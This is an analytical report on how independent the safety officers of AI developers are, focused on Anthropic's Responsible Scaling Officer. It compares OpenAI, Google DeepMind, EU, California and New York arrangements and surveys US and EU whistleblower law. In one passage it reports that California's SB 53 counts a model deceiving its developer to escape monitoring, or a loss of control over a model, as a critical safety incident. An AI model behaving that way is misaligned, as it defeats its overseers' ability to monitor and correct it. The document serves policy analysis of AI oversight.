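Under Anthropic's policy, the RSO and the chief executive together share Risk Report decisions with the board. Anthropic doesn't give the RSO a right to meet directors alone, or require the directors to hold such a meeting.

Earlier versions of the policy gave the officer a clearer reporting line to the board. Under the first, from 2023, the RSO was to report to the board and the LTBT every quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy and point out any deficiencies. This is close to what US authorities expect of a CCO. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises the board quarterly updates on possible noncompliance but does not say who will give them.

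The exception in the Sentencing Guidelines requires "express" authority because informal access depends on everyone staying on good terms, and an officer needs access most when relations are bad. Kaplan's ability to telephone a director is informal access, even though he has known some of them for years and it is hard to imagine the chief executive forbidding the call.

The people who do the daily work may need direct access to the board more than Kaplan, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer (RSO), does. When Anthropic appointed him in 2024, it also advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the teams that implement the policy. Under the Sentencing Guidelines, someone in that job should have direct access to the board, but Anthropic does not promise it to anyone below the RSO.

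#### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

A Risk Report goes to the chief executive and the RSO for approval, which most naturally means that both must agree. If so, the RSO can veto the report and the plans that depend on it. But Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly, and it provides no procedure for handling a disagreement.

Suppose the chief executive thinks a risk assessment is good enough and the RSO disagrees. On one reading, the plans stop until one of them changes his mind. On another, the chief executive prevails because the RSO works for him. Even on the first reading, the chief executive could appoint a new RSO.

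The directors might not hear about a deadlock, because the duty to notify them begins "following approval" of a report. The board then receives the decision and the critics' feedback. A deadlock produces no approval, so the procedure has no step for referring it to anyone, even though these are the disputes that most need a director's attention. The RSO could still raise it personally, and Anthropic might well tell the board as a matter of course.

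Anthropic could easily fix this by adding a sentence requiring that any disagreement go to a committee of independent directors within two days, and that the release be on hold until they decide.

Other documents could fill some of these gaps. A board committee's charter might give the RSO regular private meetings, and an employment contract might require a board vote before dismissal. The cover of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus summarises who elects the directors and how the shares vote, but does not mention the RSO. Such terms would belong in the chapters on management and governance or in the committee charters, so their absence from the cover is not evidence either way. Putting these terms in the RSP would let employees read them and quote them to the chief executive.

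### How employees report a breach

Anthropic employees who think the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has been the main recipient of these reports for years. Under the version of the policy in force in May 2025, staff could anonymously notify the RSO of possible noncompliance.

Sending a complaint to the RSO works badly if it is about the RSO, or if it is about a model that the RSO's own research group built, even if nobody accuses the officer of anything. Under version 3.4, employees must therefore have more than one possible recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, correcting any breach it confirms and documenting its findings.

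Anthropic also updated its separate reporting policy, which it issued to staff in February 2026 and posted publicly in March. According to the company, the update added reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations. The informal route is probably valuable, because many employees won't know whether they have seen a violation. For example, an engineer might notice that a safety test used last week's copy of a model, but not know whether that matters, and she is more likely to ask a question than to file a complaint against colleagues. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had not listed a newer reporting policy among its updates.

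Under the February policy, complaints about the RSO go to another senior leader. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires at least one recipient of such a complaint to be a board member. A senior leader who is also a director would satisfy both requirements. Two Anthropic executives, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are directors.

Anthropic doesn't require the director who receives the complaint to be independent, which weakens the apparent advantage of sending it to a director rather than an executive. Suppose an employee believes the RSO approved a Risk Report that ignored an alarming test result. The chief executive must also have approved that report, and he sits on the board, so he could be the director who receives the complaint. Requiring an independent director would avoid this, and Anthropic has several.

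The policy has no special procedure for complaints about the chief executive. An employee could take one to the RSO, who would have to investigate the person who may control the RSO's job.

The quarterly updates to the board are a better safeguard. They cover reports whether or not Anthropic has substantiated them, so an executive can't keep a complaint from the directors by deciding that it has no merit. If the company substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, but an urgent, unconfirmed report might have to wait for the next quarterly update. A CCO with express authority under the Sentencing Guidelines could take such a report to the board without waiting.

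### The directors an RSO would turn to

If an RSO cannot persuade the chief executive and goes to the board, whether that helps depends on who the directors are and who chose them.

At many companies, the obvious person to call is the chair, but Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president and the chief executive's sister. KSL lists two better possibilities: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and lead independent director, and the safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The committee is small enough to meet at short notice, and neither member is a manager at Anthropic. But it would be much less useful to an RSO if it can only advise the full board than if it can suspend a release.

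Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Nasdaq requires the independent directors of listed companies to meet regularly without management. They could use these meetings to hear from the RSO, but they don't have to. Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's requirement that independent directors set or recommend executives' pay because it is a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the votes for some directors. It may still choose to have them do so.

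#### The trust

The LTBT can remove the directors it elects, so they depend on it, not on the chief executive, for their seats. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority when Anthropic appointed Narasimhan. This could help an RSO considerably, because directors who do not depend on the founders for their seats can support the officer without risking their positions.

The majority was less solid shortly before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that one of the four board seats elected by the trust was vacant in October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. If all three trust-elected directors had backed an RSO against the chief executive and the other three had not, the chief executive could have settled the dispute in his own favour.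 Anthropic was expected to amend its charter again for the listing, so this problem may be gone, but in general a board vacancy can cause an RSO to lose an appeal.

The trust can't directly protect an officer, because it appoints directors and gives advice but does not run the company or set its strategy (Libnanews, 2026, *Anthropic*). If the chief executive removed an RSO, the trustees could protest, press the directors they had elected and eventually replace them. By then the model in dispute might have been on sale for months.

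Commentators also disagree about how much the trust would want to intervene. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The prospectus gives some support to the opposing view, since it lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise trustees should have. Trustees who see their job as good governance would probably care whether the company followed its procedure, but they might hesitate to back an RSO who thought a properly approved release was still too dangerous.

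#### The founders

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use their special voting share, and a majority usually decides, according to Libnanews. A founder who is RSO therefore has one vote, while the chief executive and his sister together have two. The share does not determine who is RSO.

Kaplan's own shares probably affect his independence more. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts his holding after the listing at about 239 million shares, including options and stock awards. With that much stock, he has little reason to worry about a salary review, so the chief executive can't pressure him much through pay. But a one-dollar fall in the share price reduces his wealth on paper by about $239 million, and delaying an important model could easily cause a larger fall.

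An ordinary CCO may fear that saying no will cost her a bonus. A founder who is RSO stands to lose much more, even if no superior penalizes him. He may still say no, because he can afford to lose some of his fortune and may care a great deal about the company's mission. An outsider who succeeded him on a normal salary would have neither his fortune nor his vote among the founders, and would need the formal protections that Anthropic has not written into the policy.

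### OpenAI

OpenAI gives less power to its safety staff and more to a board committee. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers severe risks such as biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. A Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation.

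An RSO whose approval is required is in a stronger position than an adviser. If OpenAI's advisory group recommends another month of testing, the chief executive can release the model without waiting. He doesn't have to replace anyone or stretch the rules, because the framework leaves the decision to him.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can then review the decision, demand reports from management and, through the board, reverse the decision. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI announced then that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

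The committee's authority became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object. Under those arrangements, the committee belongs to the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company and can require safety measures, including halting a release. Because OpenAI made these commitments to two state officials, it would be harder for the company to withdraw this power than a promise in its own framework.

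The committee still needs to learn of the problem in time. The advisory group's members are employees, and in the framework's original version, from December 2023, OpenAI's leadership appointed them for one-year terms after consulting the board. That consultation is more than Anthropic has written down for the RSO. But leadership can decline to reappoint a member who has annoyed the chief executive, and the framework does not require the committee to meet the group without executives present.

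OpenAI also has a chief compliance officer, Scott Schools, who had held the equivalent job at Uber and was hired in October 2024. He handles ordinary legal and ethical compliance, while the advisory group handles catastrophic risk. This division made sense when the safety framework was purely voluntary. It is becoming harder to maintain because California now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a breach of one can also be a compliance matter.

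### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind also relies on committees but describes them in less detail. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body has to find the safety case adequate before Google makes the model generally available.

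The February 2025 version named three bodies that might conduct the reviews: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. In September 2025 Google kept the pre-launch reviews and extended them to some large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research.

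Requiring approval from a council rather than one officer has some advantages. A chief executive can't remove the obstacle by replacing one person, and a junior member may find it easier to object if two others already have. But responsibility is also harder to assign, because members who approve a bad safety case can each blame the others.

The reviewers also have other loyalties. A chief scientist wants the research to succeed, and a chief operating officer has to keep the business running. Google's framework doesn't bar people with such jobs from reviewing safety cases. It also doesn't give the councils a reporting line to the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, or set terms for appointing and removing members. Alphabet's directors may hear about serious problems through the company's normal risk reporting, but the framework gives them no role in individual decisions.

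### What regulators add

#### The European code

The European Union's rules on conflicting duties go further than anything in the companies' own documents. Its AI Act imposes safety obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

Signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The code distinguishes four kinds of responsibility:

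- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives whose own activities create the risk, such as a head of research or a head of product.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance** belongs to internal auditors or someone comparable, who report to the board or independent body on whether the process is adequate.

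This is close to the three lines of defence in banking, with the board above them. Under the code, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also be responsible for core business activities that may create the risk, such as research and product development.

Kaplan would be a poor fit for that position, since he was still chief science officer when the company went public, according to Financial Express. Under the code, he could own the risk as a head of research, but another executive without such a job should monitor how he managed it.

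Anthropic isn't necessarily in breach, even if Kaplan is still RSO. It can give the monitoring role to another executive and treat the RSO as an owner of the risk. The bar on dual roles is also part of an arrangement that creates a presumption of compliance, and a signatory that departs from it can still argue that its own division of responsibilities is clear and suitable, though without the presumption. Even so, a company whose only senior safety officer also ran research would have to explain why. It may have to satisfy the European Commission as well as the public, because the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

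The code is much less specific about dismissal. It lists sufficient independence for risk staff, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, as signs of a healthy risk culture. It includes the part of independence that most US compliance rules neglect, but it does not give directors control over the monitoring executive's appointment, pay or removal, the protection that is strongest in the fund rule.

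#### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure they carry it out. They must also follow the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

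SB 53 does not require a safety officer. A company could comply by assigning the work to a committee or an engineering manager, provided it described the arrangement accurately. But if a developer promised in its framework that its safety officer would meet independent directors every quarter, cancelling the meetings without changing the framework could break the law. If it changed the framework instead, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law has separate rules for whistleblowers.

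California's SB 53 doesn't make every promise in the RSP enforceable. Anthropic notes in the policy that it handles SB 53 through a separate compliance framework, so a commitment might appear in one document and not the other. Anthropic could bring the RSO's independence under the law by writing it into that framework.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required each large developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Like the 1991 Sentencing Guidelines, it made rank the main condition, so under either one a chief executive could designate himself. The governor signed the bill that December in exchange for amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the requirement may not be in the final act, which takes effect in January 2027.

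#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A safety officer could take disputes to an active committee, and an auditor might notice if no officer ever did. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment.

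### The arrangements compared

The table uses the same four parts of independence as the table of US compliance rules. "Not specified" means that the framework or rule has no provision on that part, though a company may still cover it in a charter or contract.

| Arrangement | Reporting line | Board access | Appointment, pay and removal | Conflicting duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: RSO (policy version 3.4) | Not specified; approves Risk Reports with the chief executive | Sends decisions to the board and LTBT with the chief executive; no right to a private meeting | Not specified; abolishing the post would need a board vote | No restriction; the last publicly named RSO is also chief science officer |
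| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group (2025 framework) | Advises the chief executive, who decides | A board committee can review decisions and halt releases; no required private meeting with the group | Leadership appointed members yearly after consulting the board, under the 2023 version | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind: internal councils (2025 frameworks) | Not specified; a council must approve the safety case before general release | No line to Alphabet's board specified | Not specified | No restriction; senior research and operating executives have led councils |
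| EU code of practice | An executive monitors risk management | A board committee or other independent body oversees the process | Sufficient independence in general terms only | The monitoring executive may not also run research or product development |
| California SB 53 | Company must publish and follow its own governance practices | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| New York RAISE Act | Senior personnel responsible for compliance in the 2025 bill; may not have survived amendment | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
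| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, in general terms | A board committee, with no specified right for an officer to address it | Not specified | Not specified |

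## What protects an officer from dismissal

Anthropic has published no rule on who may remove its RSO, so an officer who lost the post would have to rely on employment law. That law can protect the post by limiting who may remove the officer or for what reasons, or it can protect disclosures by giving employees a remedy if their employer punishes them for reporting something.

The two protections differ mainly in when they apply. A fund adviser who wants to replace a CCO must persuade the independent directors before the CCO leaves. An employee who relies on a disclosure law has usually lost her job already, and may get compensation or her job back years later.

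Most US law that protects officers from dismissal does so by protecting disclosures. In every state except Montana, an employer can normally dismiss someone for any reason unless a statute, contract or court-made exception forbids it. Whether one of these protects a CCO can depend on what she disclosed, to whom, and even how many job titles she has.

### Sullivan v. Harnisch

Joseph Sullivan was the chief compliance officer of Peconic Partners, a hedge fund firm, and its chief operating officer, executive vice president, treasurer and secretary. He said he was also a 15% partner. William Harnisch was the majority owner and chief executive.

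Sullivan alleged that Harnisch had front-run the firm's clients by selling stock from his own and his family's accounts in anticipation of the clients' trades. Sullivan objected and insisted that Harnisch reverse the sales or otherwise put them right. Harnisch refused, yelled at him and fired him days later. The two men were also fighting over money, and Harnisch fired Sullivan within hours of a complaint from Sullivan's lawyer about a proposed agreement that would have eliminated Sullivan's stake.

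In May 2012, New York's highest court ruled, by five votes to two, that a CCO could not sue over such a dismissal even if his allegations were true. Justia's *Sullivan v Harnisch* (2012) contains the majority opinion and the dissent.

Judge Robert Smith, writing for the majority, started from Murphy, a 1983 case in which an employee said his company had fired him for telling top management about accounting improprieties. The court had rejected his claim because no constitutional provision, statute or contract protected him. It had since made only one exception, in 1992, for a lawyer named Wieder, who claimed that his law firm had fired him for insisting that it report a colleague's misconduct, as the profession's rules required. The court reasoned that any firm hiring a lawyer implicitly agrees to practise by those rules.

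Smith held that Sullivan's job was different. Sullivan did not work among fellow compliance officers in a self-regulating profession, and he had four other titles. Compliance was therefore not "at the very core and, indeed, the only purpose" of his employment. Smith accepted that federal rules required Peconic to have a CCO, but he left it to Congress to protect such officers. Congress had recently protected people who report violations to the SEC, but Sullivan had confronted only Harnisch.

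Chief Judge Jonathan Lippman, dissenting, thought compliance officers would learn from the ruling to "keep their heads down". He wanted protection to begin when an officer starts investigating, before any report to the government. He also warned that an unscrupulous employer could now defeat a claim in advance by giving its CCO a few extra titles.

Lippman was right about the titles, because other duties already weaken an officer's independence and the majority let them weaken her legal claim too. A chief science officer who also served as RSO would face the same problem in New York. Smith's deference to Congress is easier to defend, since widening the exception would have required judges to decide which of a company's many internal oversight roles it covered.

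*New York's Employment At-Will Doctrine Puts Private Company Compliance Personnel At Risk* (Cleary Gottlieb, 2012) calls New York an outlier because the state has no public-policy exception to employment at will. California's courts have recognised one since 1980, so an employee in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, can sue over a dismissal that violates a public policy found in a statute or the constitution.

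### Telling the boss or telling the regulator

Paul Somers was a vice president of Digital Realty Trust from 2010 to 2014, according to MTSU's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. He said the company fired him after he reported possible securities violations to senior managers. He had not told the SEC, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers double back pay.

A 2011 SEC rule treated people who reported internally as whistleblowers under the Dodd-Frank Act. Perkins Coie's *U.S. Supreme Court Refuses to Expand Definition of “Whistleblower” Beyond Express Definition* describes how appeals courts split over whether to accept that reading. The Supreme Court rejected it in February 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains that Dodd-Frank protects only those who report to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley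 Act does protect internal reports at listed companies, but an employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and Somers, the employee in the Supreme Court case, had missed that deadline.

This is awkward for a CCO, whose job is to raise problems inside the company first, and the SEC's reward scheme makes it more awkward. The agency pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, but generally excludes compliance and internal audit staff, who might otherwise profit from problems their employers pay them to fix. They can still qualify if they reasonably believe a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also qualify once 120 days have passed since they told the audit committee, a senior legal or compliance officer, or their supervisor.

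A chief compliance officer at a private fund adviser who tells the chief executive about a violation, then waits 120 days before going to the SEC, has no Dodd-Frank protection from retaliation during the wait. If she goes to the SEC on the first day, she is protected but may lose the whistleblower award.

### Proving why the company did it

Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage bonds for the bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to support their business strategies. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted and eventually recommended removing him, despite a recent strong review. UBS fired him in early 2012, about a month after his second complaint.

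Murray sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires an employee to show first that the report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. A jury awarded Murray $903,300. The appeal court threw out the verdict because he had not been required to prove retaliatory intent. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the law does not require such proof, so a company can be liable even if it bore the whistleblower no ill will.

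Murray lost the verdict again a year later. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit objected that the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the dismissal. Under that definition, jurors might have found for Murray just because whistleblowing tends to get people fired. The majority gave the example of a company that consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower for an unrelated reason, so that the complaint affects how the dismissal happens without helping to cause it.

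The ruling also took away the $1.77 million Murray had been awarded for legal bills, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025). On 24 November 2025, almost fourteen years after UBS fired him, the Supreme Court declined to take the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025).

Murray argued that the new test would stop employees from relying on suspicious timing and on what their employer knew (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). That probably overstates the effect, since a juror can still infer a cause from timing. In his petition, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), he counted eight circuits that use the broader definition. The Second Circuit itself listed a case from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but noted that none of the cases on its list had tested the phrase as a jury instruction.

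### California's protection for AI safety staff

The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which plainly includes an RSO. These incidents include deaths from a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition of a covered employee probably excludes a sales manager and does not mention contractors. The state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

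The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits a developer from retaliating against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of the bill's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk here means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

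To be protected, she must also report to someone the statute lists: the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Telling the chief executive is enough, so she would not face Somers's difficulty. The list does not include newspapers, and it may not include Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no obvious authority over staff. An RSO who took a concern only to the trustees might therefore not be protected.

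The burden of proof is the same as in Murray's case, and a winning employee can recover her legal fees. The most useful remedy is a quick injunction. A judge must issue an appropriate one if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer has retaliated. When considering temporary relief, the judge must also weigh the chilling effect on colleagues. The developer can't suspend the injunction by appealing. A judge could conceivably put an RSO back in her post while the case continues, which is the nearest this law comes to protecting the post.

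Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. That would keep a complaint about Anthropic's chief executive out of his quarterly briefing, though the legislature did not specify who should investigate it. Anonymity would give the RSO little protection, since colleagues could easily guess who had written a detailed complaint about a launch that only two people can approve.

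In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticised the law but counted its protection of internal reporting as a step forward. Nobody can yet judge how well this protection works, because the attorney general's annual summaries of employees' reports don't begin until January 2027.

#### Does breaking a voluntary policy count?

Once a large developer includes a promise in its published SB 53 framework, breaking that promise also breaks the law, so an employee who reports the breach is protected even if nobody is in immediate danger.

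Breaking a commitment that appears only in Anthropic's separate RSP does not by itself violate SB 53. The employee would have to show either that she reasonably saw a specific and substantial danger or that Anthropic had misled the public. The statute prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a false public claim to have followed the RSP could violate it.

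### What a stock-market listing adds

Since Anthropic's listing, Sarbanes-Oxley has protected the company's employees when they report suspected fraud or securities violations, even if only to a supervisor. According to Zuckerman's *Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Decision Clarifies Broad Scope of Protected Whistleblowing*, a judge held at an earlier stage of Murray's case that a reasonable belief is enough. An employee does not have to be right or identify a specific violation.

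The complaint has to be about something that matters to securities law, though. An RSO who says that a model could help terrorists is raising a safety problem, which Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't cover. If she adds that the company told shareholders it had finished tests it skipped, she is probably covered. The listing therefore protects her most when the company has made detailed safety claims to investors.

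A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It would also protect reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, even if the company broke no other law.

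If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, someone must reintroduce it. Grassley will then be in the minority, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that a rival draft from two House members in June 2026 also includes whistleblower protections, but would override state regulation of AI development for three years. Its drafters would need to make clear whether SB 53's protections for employees survive.

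### Europe's data protection officer

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on privacy law and monitors compliance. Under Article 38(3), her employer may not instruct her in how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. The protection covers her ordinary work, so she doesn't need to have reported a violation to qualify.

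An employer can still say that it dismissed an officer for another reason, such as a reorganisation. Germany limits this by requiring just cause for dismissing most data protection officers. Leistritz, a German company, challenged the requirement after it outsourced its data protection work and dismissed its officer in 2018. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the German rule, holding that a country may protect officers even against dismissals unrelated to their work, provided that this doesn't keep an unqualified or failing officer in the post.

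An officer can still be dismissed for holding a conflicting role. At X-FAB Dresden, a chip maker, the data protection officer also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2023 that an officer may not hold another role in which he decides why and how the organisation processes personal data. Germany's highest labour court then upheld the X-FAB officer's removal.

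An AI company could borrow both parts of this arrangement by promising not to remove the RSO for doing the job and requiring that the RSO take no part in deciding which models to train and how. Jared Kaplan would have trouble meeting the second condition while he is chief science officer. The comparison is limited because a data protection officer only advises, while an RSO also has to approve launches. Executives may find it harder to tolerate an officer they can't dismiss when that officer has more than an advisory role.

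### When the officer is personally liable

The SEC sometimes charges chief compliance officers personally. In 2015, Andrew Ceresney, then its head of enforcement, described three kinds of case: the officer took part in the misconduct, misled regulators, or wholly failed to carry out a responsibility that was clearly hers.

The last kind is the controversial one. In April 2015 the SEC fined the asset manager BlackRock $12 million after one of its fund managers ran an energy business that formed a joint venture with a company his funds held. BlackRock's CCO, Bartholomew Battista, paid $60,000 because the firm lacked an adequate policy on employees' outside activities. Daniel Gallagher, an SEC commissioner, voted against this settlement and a similar one. He argued that CCOs would learn to avoid taking ownership of their firms' policies, since whoever wrote a policy would be blamed for its gaps.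 Another commissioner, Luis Aguilar, replied that the SEC rarely charged CCOs and that those who did their jobs had little to fear.

Liability can strengthen an officer in an argument with her chief executive. The risk of losing her career is a better reason to refuse than having doubts, and it is hard for him to call it disloyal. But liability can also lead capable people to turn down the job, or to spend their time documenting that they weren't at fault. I know of no good measure of which effect is larger, and the commissioners argued mostly from judgment.

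The Treasury's case against Thomas Haider, a former CCO of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, is closer to an RSO's position. Its financial crimes unit alleged that Haider could have cut off outlets he had strong reason to think were defrauding customers, but did not. An officer with that kind of power is more accountable for failing to act. The unit sought $1 million from him in 2014 and settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from similar work.

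An RSO has this kind of power but faces little of the liability. SB 53's penalties fall on the developer, so she can't tell the chief executive that California will fine the RSO personally for signing. But now that Anthropic has public shareholders, the SEC could bring a case against an officer who knowingly helped to mislead them about safety.

### An RSO refuses a launch

Suppose a later RSO, with a normal salary and no founder's shares, works in San Francisco for a listed developer. On Monday she refuses to approve a launch because a test suggests the model gives expert-level help with a dangerous virus, and the safeguards in the company's SB 53 framework aren't ready. She emails her reasons to the chief executive. On Thursday he moves her to a research job at the same salary, and on Friday her successor approves the launch.

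An officer reassigned to a research job would first have to show that the move harmed her, which is possible even if her pay stays the same. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld a railway worker's retaliation claim under civil rights law after her employer moved her from driving a forklift to harder, dirtier track work at the same pay. Losing a senior post with a say over launches could well count as harm too, though the argument is harder if the research job is pleasant.

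Under Sarbanes-Oxley, it would not help the chief executive much to say that he was relieving the officer of a job she had come to hate. Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent* notes that the Supreme Court thought it made no difference whether UBS believed Murray would be happier in a role without certification duties. The chief executive would have a stronger argument if he said he had lost confidence in the officer's scientific judgment. A court would then have to decide whether he dismissed her for her judgment or for the email in which she expressed it, and no court has yet decided such a case under SB 53.

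| Law | Does Monday's email protect her? | What she could get |
|---|---|---|
| New York common law, if she worked there | No, unless a contract or statute helps her | Nothing |
| California's public-policy exception | Uncertain, because she still has a job | Damages |
| SB 53 | Probably: she told her superior about a serious danger and a breach of the framework | An injunction, perhaps restoring her to the post, and legal fees |
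| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if she also reported suspected fraud or a securities violation | Reinstatement and back pay, if she complains within 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank | No, unless she had also reported a securities violation to the SEC | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| Federal AI whistleblower bill | Probably, if Congress had passed it | Nothing yet |
| A rule like the EU's for data protection officers | Yes, and she would not have needed to send it | A ruling that her removal was unlawful |
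| A rule like the one for fund CCOs | She would not need it, because the directors would vote before she left | A hearing before Thursday |

Anthropic's anti-retaliation policy might also support a contract claim. Sullivan made a similar claim but could not point to any written statement of the policy he relied on.

Her legal position depends heavily on how she worded the email. If she wrote only that she was "not comfortable" with the launch, the company could argue that she had disclosed nothing. She would be better off describing the test result, citing the part of the framework that the launch would breach and, if it is true, saying that shareholders have been told otherwise. Even so, a judge who acted within a week would be too late to stop Friday's launch, and might have no power under SB 53's whistleblower provisions to reverse it. Sending a copy of the email to an independent director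 on Monday might be more effective.

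## Arguments for and against independence

Economists who study hierarchies have good arguments both for distancing an officer from the executives she monitors and for keeping her close to them. Distance makes it safer for her to object, but if she is too distant, she may never learn about the problems she should object to. Some legal scholars doubt that compliance structures do much good.

### The case for independence

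The classic argument for independence comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), which models an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner can't tell whether a good result came from hard work or easy conditions. The supervisor, who reports to the owner, sometimes can. She can hide evidence but can't invent it.

When conditions are easy, the worker wants the owner to think they are hard, because he then gets full pay for little effort. If the supervisor has evidence that conditions are easy, the worker can offer her a share of what he gains from her silence. To get an honest report, the owner must pay her at least as much for speaking as the worker would pay for her silence. This makes supervision more expensive, so the owner relies on it less. Tirole concluded that such coalitions between worker and supervisor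 can greatly reduce both supervision and communication.

At an AI developer, the directors correspond to the owner, the chief executive to the worker, and the safety officer to the supervisor. The chief executive doesn't need to bribe the safety officer, because he can legally offer her a bonus, a larger team or another year in her job, all at the company's expense. The directors could try to outbid him, but it would be cheaper to take away his control over her pay and dismissal.

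How much this matters depends on whether others can verify the officer's evidence. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studied a similar organisation and found that the possibility of collusion costs the owner nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, which others can verify. When nobody can verify the supervisor's reports, the owner may be unable to use them at all. The log of a failed safety test is fairly hard information. An officer's opinion that a model seems to be hiding its abilities is much softer, so the directors have more reason to worry about who influences her.

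### What an officer stands to lose

An example with invented figures shows why it matters who can dismiss a safety officer. The day before a launch, the officer finds a flaw in the tests. If she says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the flaw will come to light and end her career, which she values at $4 million. Silence therefore has an expected cost of $400,000.

If she objects, nobody will blame her for the flaw, but there is a 40% chance that the chief executive will dismiss her. Dismissal would cost her $1.5 million in pay and shares, so objecting has an expected cost of $600,000. She keeps quiet unless a clear conscience is worth another $200,000 to her.

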